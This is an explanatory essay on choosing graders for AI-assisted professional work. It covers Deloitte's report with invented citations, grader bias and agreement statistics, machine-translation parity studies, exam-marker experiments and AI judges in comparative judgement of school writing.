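# Who should grade professional work done with AI

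## What a grader contributes and who can serve as one

Studies of AI at work usually need people to judge the results. A programmer can run software against a set of tests, but no such test exists for a legal memo, a translation or a market report. Researchers therefore recruit graders, who judge the quality of finished work for a study or a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems). Graders may be people who practise the trade or hold senior posts in it, examiners, editors, academics, the client who commissioned the work and has to use it, or customers who buy the product. A finding that AI matches professionals, or improves what they produce, depends partly on who the graders are and what they are able to notice.

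In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found references in the report to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Tadros and Karp (2025), *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. Rudge was a specialist from outside both the firm and the department. One clue, according to Paoli (2025), *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, was a book Rudge had never heard of, attributed to a Sydney colleague but on a subject outside that colleague's field.

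According to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte cited a real article, under the wrong title, to support modular system design, when the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. A grader can identify an invented book by searching a library catalogue, but must know the literature to notice that a real article doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

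A deputy secretary of the department, which was the client, wrote that the errors risked undermining the credibility of the analysis. She or he asked for the last instalment of 97,587.11 Australian dollars back, because that payment depended on a report of professional standard. Yet in October a spokesman said that the substance of the review stood and the recommendations had not changed. Rudge said nobody could trust the recommendations. Neither judgment was based on redoing the analysis, so it remained unclear whether the advice was sound. Similar cases have followed. Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, reported fake footnotes in PwC's reports on the Middle East. Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, reported an accusation that Accenture's research contained as many as 15 fictitious citations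 and case studies.

Suppose an ordinary market report, written with AI help, recommends buying a company's shares. A fellow analyst would probably check the forecast first and might see at once that it ignores a new competitor, but could easily skim past jargon that an outsider wouldn't understand. A senior partner would ask whether the firm can put its name to the report, but may not have rebuilt a spreadsheet in years. A professional examiner would catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence and would hold the fortieth report to the same standard as the first, but would have little idea whether a 30% profit margin is normal in the industry. The client knows what decision the report is for. An academic would check the sources and methods, perhaps more thoroughly than that decision requires.

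There is some evidence that clients and academics look at different things here. Brown, Call and colleagues (2013), in *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, surveyed 365 analysts who write such reports for banks and brokers. The analysts ranked industry knowledge as the largest influence on their pay and client votes as the second, and said that accurate earnings forecasts had little direct effect. Academic research on analysts has concentrated on those forecasts, partly because they are easy to quantify. (Only about 11% of the analysts approached replied, and the survey covers clients' wishes only as analysts perceive them.)

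Recent studies of AI-written business reports have chosen different kinds of graders. *Mind2Report* (2026), which presents a system for producing commercial reports, had three commercial experts, including financial analysts, score each report. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) instead recruited three people who had used stock market reports professionally within the previous month. The analysts are better placed to judge workmanship and the users to judge usefulness, and a high score from one group does not imply a high score from the other.

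### Knowing the trade and knowing how to judge

Domain expertise is the skill and knowledge a person gains by doing the kind of work being graded. Evaluation experience is practice in judging other people's work, as examiners, editors, managers and curators have. The two are easy to confuse because many senior professionals have both, but a person can have one without the other. A semiconductor analyst can write reports for ten years without ever having to rank fifty strangers' reports or give credit to a sound approach unlike their own. An examiner who does this every summer may know nothing about semiconductors.

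Experienced evaluators also work within institutions that keep their grading consistent. Walland and Benton (2026) explain in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* that English exam boards slip scripts already marked by senior markers into junior markers' piles and compare the results. Few studies of AI at work run a similar check on the professionals who grade for them.

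The word "expert" can cover either quality. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which tested a system that writes surveys of research literature, used three "domain experts" with experience in AI research and in assessing surveys. They graded all 30 topics, nine of them outside computer science. The researchers acknowledged that they had not recruited a specialist for every topic or asked the graders to verify every technical claim. Such graders can judge organisation and completeness, but their scores are much weaker evidence that a survey of an unfamiliar field is correct. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to state the number of graders, their qualifications and affiliations, how they were recruited, and how well they agreed.

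A grader's lack of domain expertise does more harm when the AI's writing is fluent. Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that a gibberish summary of a book is easy to reject, but to judge a coherent one, the grader may have to read the book, check facts and know the subject.

### Three ways to collect a verdict

A rubric is a written list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for the market report might allot ten points to the forecast, five to sources and five to clarity. In holistic judgement, the grader gives one overall verdict without adding up separate criteria. In a blind pairwise comparison, the grader sees two pieces of work, without knowing who or what made them, and says which is better. Many such comparisons yield a ranking. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing things than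 at scoring them one at a time. Walland and Benton even told essay markers that "Gut reaction/instinct is fine".

Comparison and holistic judgement are separate choices, since a grader can also compare two reports criterion by criterion. Blinding, a third choice, keeps a grader's opinion of AI out of the grade only if the grader cannot guess the author from the style.

A rubric shows the grounds for a grade, but someone has to decide what goes into it. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders wrote their own rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two graders' rubrics for the same case differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. Graders also need expertise to apply a finished rubric. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, measured agreement among five AI evaluators on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).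 Agreement was 0.46 when the evaluators gave a holistic verdict and 0.33 when they used a detailed rubric. It rose to 0.55 only after specialists added notes on what to look for in each task. Human graders may respond differently, but the result suggests that a detailed rubric is not a substitute for domain expertise.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated grading gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which the grade measures the quality it is meant to measure. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. Any two markers will agree on the score, but it reveals very little about how well the child writes. An evaluator that measured only the length of essays would be even more reliable. High reliability therefore does not guarantee validity, though low reliability limits it, because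 a grade that changes with every grader cannot track anything closely.

Researchers can raise reliability without changing validity, sometimes by design. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), online graders with a master's degree or doctorate scored essays on blockchain, carbon capture and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The researchers told them that they would have a better chance of a $10 bonus if their scores were similar to other graders' scores. This discourages careless scoring, but it also gives graders a reason to keep a mark near the middle when they spot an error that the others will probably miss.

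### Why more graders of one kind are not enough

A simple model makes the difference precise. Suppose that the grade from grader *i* is

grade = *q* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *q* is the true quality of the work, *b* is a shared bias, meaning an error that all graders of this kind make in the same direction, and *e*ᵢ is individual noise. The noise covers lapses of attention and also lasting personal leanings, including the private taste that matters so much in art and fiction. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and is independent from one grader to the next, the average of *n* grades has noise of σ/√*n*. The bias stays at *b* however large *n* becomes.

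Let one grader's noise have a standard deviation of 1 point and let the shared bias be 0.5. Nine graders cut the noise to 1/√9, or 0.33 points, and leave the bias at 0.5. The typical total error is the square root of *b*² + σ²/*n*:

| Graders | Shared bias | Noise in the average | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
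| 4, of a better-suited kind | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Four well-chosen graders do as well as a hundred graders with the larger bias. The 95% confidence interval around the hundred graders' average extends only about 0.2 points either way, so the average looks precise, but the interval will nearly always exclude the true value.

A bias that all graders share distorts a comparison only if it favors one kind of work. If all graders are half a point too generous to everything, the error cancels when they compare an AI-written report with a human one. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, makes this point about rankings of AI models, where only a bias toward particular models can change the winner. Suppose, however, that graders add half a point for tidy headings and confident prose. This is a presentation effect, the part of a grade that comes from formatting, length or style rather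 than content. If only the AI report has such headings and prose, it will score half a point higher than a human report of equal substance, even when the graders are blinded.

Real graders share some biases and differ in others. Arbuzov models this middle case with a correlation ρ between the graders' biases. A panel of *k* graders then removes bias only as well as *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent graders would. For example, if twelve graders with much the same training have ρ = 0.9, they remove bias only as well as 1.1 independent graders, though their noise falls to 0.29 of one grader's. The 0.9 is an illustration, and Arbuzov has not estimated it from a real panel.

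*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared error among AI judges. Nine models from seven families classified how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. For panels of ten human annotators, the estimate was 4.0 to 5.8, under the rough assumption that annotators are interchangeable. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, so a mistake that most people make would not count as an error. Nobody has produced comparable figures for analysts or lawyers grading professional work.

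Noise in the grades still matters. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rating the same outputs differed by 0.67 points on average, while the improvement under study was 0.39 points. When graders differ by more than the effect being measured, a study needs more graders or more pieces of work before the kind of grader can make much difference.

### What agreement can show

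Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how closely, different graders give the same verdict on the same work. Raw agreement is simply the share of cases in which two graders match. Some matches happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for them:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is at the chance level.

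In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate training chose the better of two AI-written research reports, and pairs of them agreed 58% of the time. Chance gives about 50%, so kappa is roughly (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.16. Christodoulou and Wheadon put agreement between two people comparing pieces of children's creative writing at about 85%, a kappa of 0.70. But if two partners each approve 90% of the reports they see, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. Raw figures, such as the 71% agreement between graders in *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of occupational tasks, therefore need to be reported with the grading scale. GDPval's graders could also declare a tie, which is one reason its developers considered kappa less suitable.

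Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared bias. In the model above, subtracting one grader's score from another's cancels both *q* and *b*, leaving only the difference in noise. Two graders who both admire confident prose will agree more because they share that preference. When Kohli's nine AI judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9% of the time. To detect a shared bias, researchers need something outside the panel: work with known faults, a later outcome, or graders of another kind.

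### When a buyer can judge quality

Clients and customers seem to be natural graders, since the work is for them. A classification from economics helps show when their verdict is informative. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which a buyer can determine by inspection before the purchase, from experience qualities, such as the taste of tinned fish, which the buyer learns only afterwards. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. A patient may feel better after treatment and still not know whether it was the treatment they needed. *The Economics of Credence Goods* notes that buyers in such markets may also not know which quality they received.

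One piece of work can have all three kinds of quality. The client sees the layout of a market report immediately and finds out within weeks whether the report was useful in a meeting. The client may never learn whether the analysis was competent, because a recommendation can make or lose money whether it was good or careless. The boundaries between the three kinds also depend on how much checking the buyer is willing to pay for. Anyone could have looked up the references in Deloitte's report, but the department published it and learned of the problem from a journalist.

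Even professional investors, who can compare advice with later share prices, may struggle to judge its quality. The magazine *Institutional Investor* ranks analysts by surveying them. *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?* (Emery and Li, 2009) found that an analyst's place in the ranking depended more on recognition than on performance, and that the stars' recommendations in the following year were no better than those of other analysts. *Are Stars’ Opinions Worth More?* (Fang and Yasuda, 2013), which used a partly different period and method, found that buying on the top-ranked analysts' advice earned 0.3% a month more than buying on other analysts' advice, after adjustment for risk, even for investors without early access to it. If researchers with more than a decade of price data disagree about whether the stars give better advice, a client can't expect to see the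 difference in a single report.

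## Machine translation: crowd workers and professional translators

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run human evaluations of competing translation systems since 2006, so researchers in this field have had more time than those in most others to debate who should grade. In one 2018 dispute, researchers claimed that a machine had matched professional translators. Within months, other researchers reached the opposite conclusion, partly because they used different graders.

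Microsoft claimed human parity in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), which defines parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. The graders were bilingual crowd workers, people hired online for short tasks, with 15 in each round. A worker saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Workers saw the sentences in random order, without the rest of the article. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5.

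These workers could tell a poor translation from a good one. The researchers excluded anyone who missed deliberately damaged translations, and those who remained gave Google's system of the time only 54.1. It was less clear whether the workers could tell a good translation from a very good one.

### Graders, context and source texts

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience to judge Microsoft's published translations in blind pairwise comparisons. Four translators compared two English versions with the Chinese source and chose the one that better expressed its meaning. Four others, all native English speakers, saw only the English versions and chose the one written in better English. Each group judged single sentences and whole articles.

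| Question and material | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| English, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| English, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The first row is closest to Microsoft's test, and the difference there is not significant. So replacing crowd workers with professionals didn't overturn the result by itself. With whole articles, the professionals significantly preferred the human translation, because Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately and could be inconsistent from one sentence to the next. In one article it translated the name of a Hong Kong event as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" and, a sentence later, as "Python Cultural Festival". A grader who sees only the second sentence in English has little reason to object.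 The question graders were asked also mattered, since the professionals preferred the human version's English even in single sentences, and Microsoft had asked only about meaning.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared two kinds of grader. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology ranked the same translations in article order, with the neighbouring Chinese sentences in view. Converted into scores, the professionals' rankings put the human translation at 2.25 and Microsoft's at 1.20, a significant difference. The researchers' rankings put them at 1.32 and 0.94, a difference that was not significant.

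Since everyone saw the same context, the wider gap among professionals suggests that the graders themselves differed. But part of the gap may be noise, because the researchers agreed with each other less (a kappa of 0.13, against 0.25 for the professionals), and inconsistent rankings bring all the scores closer together. Google's system, the weakest of the three, trailed the human translation by 5.7 points among professionals and 3.6 among researchers. Microsoft's shortfall was 18% of that range for the professionals and 11% for the researchers, so the groups still differ, but by less. The two groups also differed in native language. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers, while one of the two professionals was a native English speaker, and Läubli and colleagues suspected that native speakers of the source language are more lenient toward literal translations.

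Another flaw was in the test sentences. About half the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original text. Toral and colleagues reanalysed the crowd workers' scores for only the sentences first written in Chinese, and found that the workers had rated the human translation significantly higher than the machine translation, a difference that was hidden when the scores for all the sentences were combined.

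No study cleanly separates how much graders, context and source texts each contributed to the change, and neither team asked crowd workers to compare whole articles. The two teams later combined their results in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), which recommended using professional translators, whole documents, original source texts and a separate judgement of fluency. By then, WMT had adopted original texts and document context. An English-to-Czech system outscored the human translation at WMT in 2018, but under the new procedure in 2019, the human translation was significantly better than the same system. The evidence that context and source texts mattered is at least as strong as the evidence that the choice of graders did.

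### Marking errors one by one

A larger study made it easier to isolate the graders. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, regraded translations from WMT's 2020 competition, with ten versions of each text, including two or three by people. Their main method was a form of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a rubric for errors. It works as follows:

1. A professional translator reads each segment (usually a sentence) in its document and marks the errors, up to the five worst.
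2. The translator assigns each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error is a real mistake in meaning or grammar, a minor one is an imperfection, and a neutral mark records a personal opinion.
3. A major error costs 5 points, a minor one 1, minor punctuation 0.1 and a neutral mark nothing. A segment too garbled to analyse costs 25.
4. The researchers add up the points, average them over three translators and then average over all segments. Lower scores are better.

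Suppose a translation mistranslates "profit" as "revenue", contains an awkward phrase and has a misplaced quotation mark. The first translator marks all three errors and gives 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1 points. The second marks only the wrong word, for 5 points. The third considers the wrong word minor and also marks the awkward phrase, for 2 points. The segment's score is the average, 13.1 / 3, or about 4.4.

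The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. They did not base the weight on how much harm an error does, and for a client signing a contract, one wrong clause could easily be worse than fifty awkward phrases.

For comparison, crowd workers and a separate group of professionals also scored the translations from 0 to 6, both with the document in view. Here are the ranks of four of the Chinese-to-English translations:

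| Translation | WMT's crowd (of 9) | Crowd, 0–6 (of 10) | Professionals, 0–6 (of 10) | Professionals, MQM (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human version | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

WMT's crowd workers compared each translation with the first human version instead of the Chinese original, which may explain some of their ranking. The two middle columns share a scale, so they allow a fairer comparison of the graders, although the professionals gave three scores per segment and the crowd workers gave one. The last two columns are nearly identical across all ten translations, so whether professionals marked errors or gave a holistic score hardly affected the ranking. Error marking did show larger gaps, with 3.43 and 3.62 penalty points for the human versions and 5.03 for the best machine translation.

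The English-to-German results contain a clear example of a bias shared by crowd workers. One of the human translations was an existing translation that linguists had reworded as much as they could. The 276 crowd workers gave it an average of 5.04 out of 6, below two machine translations. Six professionals gave it 4.32, above every machine translation, the best of which got 3.95. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. If so, adding more crowd workers would not have corrected the ranking.

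Professional translators also differ in strictness. In Chinese-to-English, the strictest translator gave an average of 6.27 points and the most lenient gave 3.50. This did little to distort the ranking because each translator graded all ten versions of the documents they received.

### Who grades now, and how machines compare

Those systems date from 2017 to 2020, and newer ones surpassed them long ago. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human grading for 15 language pairs, on harder texts including news, social media, speech and fiction. For most pairs, the graders marked major and minor errors and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 14 pairs. Translations by professional agencies reached the top group in only six, so in most pairs the best system scored significantly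 higher than the human translation.

The graders' backgrounds varied a lot, though the paper's abstract describes them as professional annotators. Professional translators graded translations into Estonian, Icelandic and Korean, and from Japanese into Chinese. Linguists, researchers and students at Charles University in Prague graded three language pairs involving Czech. Paid crowd workers, whom the company Toloka had selected for good performance on its platform, graded six pairs, including English to Russian and English to Arabic.

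In the same paper's breakdown of 13 language pairs, the human translation was in the top group for all four pairs that professional translators graded, but for only one of the four that crowd workers graded. This fits the older finding that crowds undervalue human work, but the languages and translation agencies also differed. Two AI evaluators gave the Russian human translation the lowest average score of the 13, so the crowd may have been right to mark it down.

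High agreement does not show which graders were better. Three crowd graders of Arabic had a correlation of 0.96, while 39 translators and linguists grading Chinese had 0.23. But two crowd graders of Ukrainian, with a correlation of 0.64, spent about 0.3 seconds per source word. At that pace, most people could read either the original or the translation but would struggle to compare them.

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when graders take longer. They had 13 professional translators and a group of in-house evaluators regrade English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 campaign. The translators also used a more detailed error scheme. The in-house evaluators spoke good English but did not need translation experience.

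| Graders | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's graders | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

WMT's graders could not separate seven of the eight translations in this sample by overall quality score, while the professionals sorted the eight into seven levels. The in-house evaluators used the same procedure as WMT's graders but marked five times as many errors, which suggests that how graders are chosen and how long they spend matter more than the grading form. The professionals were both better qualified and slower, so the study can't separate the effects of skill and patience. A longer list of errors also doesn't prove better grading, because there is no answer key.

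The professionals gave the human translation 80.8 out of 100 for accuracy, below two machine systems at 83.7 and 82.4. They rated it highest for fluency, at 87.1, compared with 84.1 for the best machine system. A single overall score would not show this difference. The systems are from 2024, and the fluency gap may have closed since.

Future WMT campaigns may provide less evidence about human translators. WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations for this year's campaign would be machine output, either edited by people or put through automatic selection and review. Comparing machines with such references cannot show how they rank against a translator who works without machine output.

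### Translators' loyalties and readers' needs

Professional translators' verdicts are hard to explain by loyalty alone, though they have an interest in finding that machines are worse, and an experienced translator might recognise machine prose even in a blind comparison. In 2018 they chose the machine translation slightly more often than the human one when judging the meaning of single sentences. Both of Toral's professionals ranked a human translation that left out the word "loft" from a sentence about a loft makeover below Microsoft's machine translation. Läubli and colleagues also ordered a second human translation from another agency, which edited it heavily for fluent English. Professionals comparing whole articles found the first human version more accurate 64% of the time and the edited one 27%. They did not significantly prefer the edited version to the machine translation on accuracy.

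Translators also learn the same conventions, so they may value consistent terms and free, idiomatic phrasing more than readers do. Blinding doesn't correct for this. One partial check is an error count by a bilingual member of the 2020 team, who reviewed 150 sentences without knowing the source of each version. They found at least one error in 81 sentences of the first human translation, 103 of the edited one and 118 of the machine's. This is the order one would expect from the professionals' verdicts, though the team doing the count doubted parity.

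None of these studies asked the readers for whom news is translated to grade the translations. A reader who knows no Chinese cannot judge a translation's accuracy (a credence quality), so bilingual graders are indispensable for that. Such a reader can judge whether the English is clear and pleasant, but in 2018 professionals judged fluency too. Leaving readers out matters more for fiction, which received the highest scores at WMT in 2025. Kocmi and colleagues caution that graders who look for errors may reward a translation that is technically clean but loses the author's voice or is less enjoyable to read.

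Researchers have proposed testing readers' comprehension instead, by asking them questions about the translated text. If the original said that profit rose and a reader answers that revenue did, the answer exposes a serious error that the reader didn't know was there. An awkward phrase that leaves every answer correct would not lower the translation's score, even if a translator disliked it.

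## Exam scripts and circus acts: practising a skill and judging it

Exam boards can separate the effects of background and training more clearly than the translation studies did, because they can give people of different backgrounds the same training and the same scripts. They also have a practical reason to try, since many countries require markers to have taught the subject and British boards have struggled to find enough teachers.

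### Marking without having taught

Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006), in *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?*, had 57 people mark the same 98 scripts from a national English test for 14-year-olds. All of them had studied English at university. They were graduates who had never taught or marked, trainee teachers with a little classroom practice, teachers with at least three years' experience who had never marked an external exam, and experienced markers who had both taught and marked external exams.

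Everyone received much the same training as real markers: two days of instruction, practice scripts that a supervisor checked, and feedback on an early batch, including the chief marker's marks and comments on ten scripts. The chief marker had marked every script, and his marks counted as correct.

| Group | People | Correlation, whole test | Correlation, Shakespeare reading | Correlation, Shakespeare writing | Same level as chief marker | Average gap in marks (of 100) |
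|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 17 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 59% | 7.0 |
| Trainee teachers | 16 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 61% | 6.5 |
| Teachers | 15 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 63% | 6.1 |
| Experienced markers | 9 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 59% | 6.9 |

The correlations show how closely a marker's scores rose and fell with the chief marker's. They are not affected by strictness, so a marker who is always five marks too harsh can still have a perfect correlation. The last two columns do reflect strictness, and the differences between groups in those columns were not significant.

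The test had 13 short reading questions, a long writing task and two tasks on Shakespeare. The correlations of the groups' marks with the chief marker's did not differ significantly on the short questions or, more surprisingly, on the long writing task, which was worth 30 marks. The graduates matched the chief marker significantly less closely than the experienced markers did on both Shakespeare tasks, and the trainees did so on the Shakespeare reading task.

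Teachers who were new to exam marking did about as well as experienced markers throughout. After two days of training, experience of marking exams gave no visible advantage, although a study with only nine experienced markers could easily miss a small one. (Teachers also mark their own pupils' work, so they were hardly new to judging.)

After seeing the results, Royal-Dawson and Baird suspected that the Shakespeare tasks required familiarity with how schools teach the plays. They proposed that machines or trained people without subject knowledge could mark questions whose mark scheme covers every acceptable answer. Questions with vaguer criteria would need a marker who knows the subject, and only those that also depend heavily on a particular course would need a teacher. The researchers acknowledged that it may be hard to identify the course-dependent questions before comparing how different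 markers handle them.

The choice of individual marker mattered at least as much as the choice between graduates and teachers. Correlations with the chief marker's marks for the whole test ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 among graduates and from 0.89 to 0.96 among teachers, so the best graduate was closer to the chief marker than the average teacher was. Even so, about four in ten pupils got a different level from the one the chief marker gave them.

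The study defined one examiner's marks as correct, so it measured how well people can learn his standard. If he undervalued an unusual essay, a marker who also undervalued it would count as accurate.

A larger comparison, Meadows and Billington's *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, included people with no background in the subject. In it, 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates from other disciplines marked parts of 199 scripts from GCSE English, an exam taken at about 16. Overall, the groups were equally accurate, but the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates. QCA, the public body then responsible for national tests, said in *Research into marking quality* (2009) that the study had found no good reason to consider examiners' backgrounds in recruitment. It nevertheless gave priority to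 qualified teachers when it recruited markers for the tests at age 11.

### What training changes

Markers can differ in severity (how harsh they are on average) and in consistency (whether they apply the same standard from one script to the next). In the late 1990s the language-testing researcher Sara Weigle compared new and experienced markers of essays by students learning English. Before training, the new markers tended to be harsher and less consistent. Training narrowed the gap and made each marker's scores more predictable, but markers still differed in severity. Differences in severity are less harmful than inconsistency, because an exam board can add five marks to the scores of someone who is always five marks too harsh, but it cannot correct the scores of someone whose standard changes from day to day.

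Training seems to help people less when they already know the job. According to *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?*, earlier researchers found that a standardisation meeting, where examiners agree on how to apply the mark scheme, had little effect by itself on experienced biology examiners. Two days of training also failed to give graduates whatever the teachers knew about Shakespeare in the classroom.

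An exam board can also make the marking easier. *Research Matters* (2007), a journal on exam research, describes greater expertise and less demanding marking as two routes to accuracy. Bramley (2009), in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, reports the general finding that less subjective mark schemes produce more reliable marks. But a board that removes every question requiring judgement ends up with something like the ten-word spelling test. Training can also give every marker the trainer's blind spot, because they all learn the same standard.

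### Comparative judgement

A judge who only has to say which of two scripts is better cannot be too harsh or too lenient. Comparative judgement makes use of this. Many judges each make quick holistic decisions about pairs of scripts, and a statistical model fits all the decisions to one scale. A common choice is the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each script *i* a strength *s*ᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers script *i* to script *j* is

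P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Suppose judges compare scripts A and B 15 times and prefer A in 10, then compare B and C 15 times and prefer B in 10. A is twice as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, so if C has a strength of 1, B has 2 and A has 4. The model predicts that A would beat C in 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of comparisons, although nobody has compared them. Scores are usually the logarithms of the strengths (here 0, 0.69 and 1.39), so that equal gaps in score mean equal odds of winning.

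If judges then compared A with C and chose A 12 times out of 15, the strengths would stay the same. If they mostly chose C, no set of strengths could match all three results. Researchers would then use the strengths that made the observed decisions most probable, and the poor match could mean that judges were looking for different things. Researchers can also add terms for length or formatting, as some rankings of AI models do.

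A thousand scripts form 499,500 pairs, but judges need to compare only a small fraction of them because the other results can be predicted.

*Comparative Judgement*, a summary of the method by the exam board AQA, cites a review in which its reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than examiners usually achieve with a mark scheme. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, studied GCSE English essays that had been both compared and marked, and checked which scores better predicted the pupils' results elsewhere. They concluded that the number of judgements, rather than comparison itself, could explain any advantage. A script is judged many times in a comparative exercise but often has only one marker in an ordinary exam.

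### AI judges alongside teachers

No More Marking, the company where Christodoulou and Wheadon work, has used comparative judgement on about 3 million pieces of school writing. In January 2025 it reported that in early tests of AI judges, a model changed 23% of its decisions when the two stories swapped places, and that misleading comments could sway it. Teachers had shown almost no position bias, choosing the script on the left in 51% of 37 million decisions.

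For a trial two months later, the company had the AI judge every pair in both orders. The AI agreed with 81% of teachers' 3,640 decisions on writing by 11- and 12-year-olds, according to Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment*. Teachers had agreed with one another 87% of the time in the previous assessment of that age group. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes a larger assessment in autumn 2025, with about 70,000 scripts from 177 schools. The AI agreed with 83% of nearly 134,000 teacher decisions, and most disagreements were about scripts of similar quality. In half of the disagreements, the scripts were 15 points or less apart on a scale from roughly 300 to 700, and in only 324 were they more than 80 points apart.

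These figures may make the AI look slightly better than it is. The company checks each teacher's decision against a scale built from many AI decisions, and an average should be steadier than one judge's decision.

No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* compares schools that used AI judges for 7- and 8-year-olds' writing with schools that used only teachers. The average score was 493 in both groups. The AI-judged group had fewer very high and very low scores, with a standard deviation of 39 compared with 46, but schools chose their own method, so their pupils may have differed. In history, where judges have to consider knowledge as well as writing, the AI agreed with 77% of teachers' decisions. The AI may be worse at judging history, or the essays may be harder to compare, but we can't tell which without knowing how often history teachers agree with one another.

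No More Marking reviewed the largest disagreements and asked schools to do the same. Its *Can you find the AI howler?* attributes every one of them to human error. Some teachers had clicked the wrong button, and others had undervalued good writing in bad handwriting. The AI avoids this presentation effect by working from a typed transcript. But the company's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) acknowledges that the transcription sometimes improves the pupil's writing by adding sense that wasn't there, which can lead to the wrong decision. The company sells this service, so an outside review of the disagreements would be more convincing.

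Another limit of comparison is that it ranks scripts without showing whether the best one deserves full marks. The best of ten poor market reports would still come first. In a pilot that No More Marking (2026) ran with 14 secondary schools, AI judges ranked answers to practice GCSE papers and teachers set the standard. Each teacher marked the equivalent of six or seven scripts with the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the AI's marks. The company then adjusted the AI's scale to fit the teachers' marks, and a senior marker could overrule any result. In its account, the company calls the pilot very successful but gives no figures for accuracy.

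Results with older students have been less encouraging. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* reports that AI marks fell in the same degree band as human marks only 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university. The AI pulled marks toward the middle and gave too much weight to length and vocabulary. *Using AI in marking* (2026), from England's exam regulator Ofqual, adds that students have a right to challenge a mark, which is harder when nobody can reliably explain how an AI arrived at it. The same objection applies when a teacher makes a quick choice between two scripts without giving reasons.

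### Who can predict a hit at the circus

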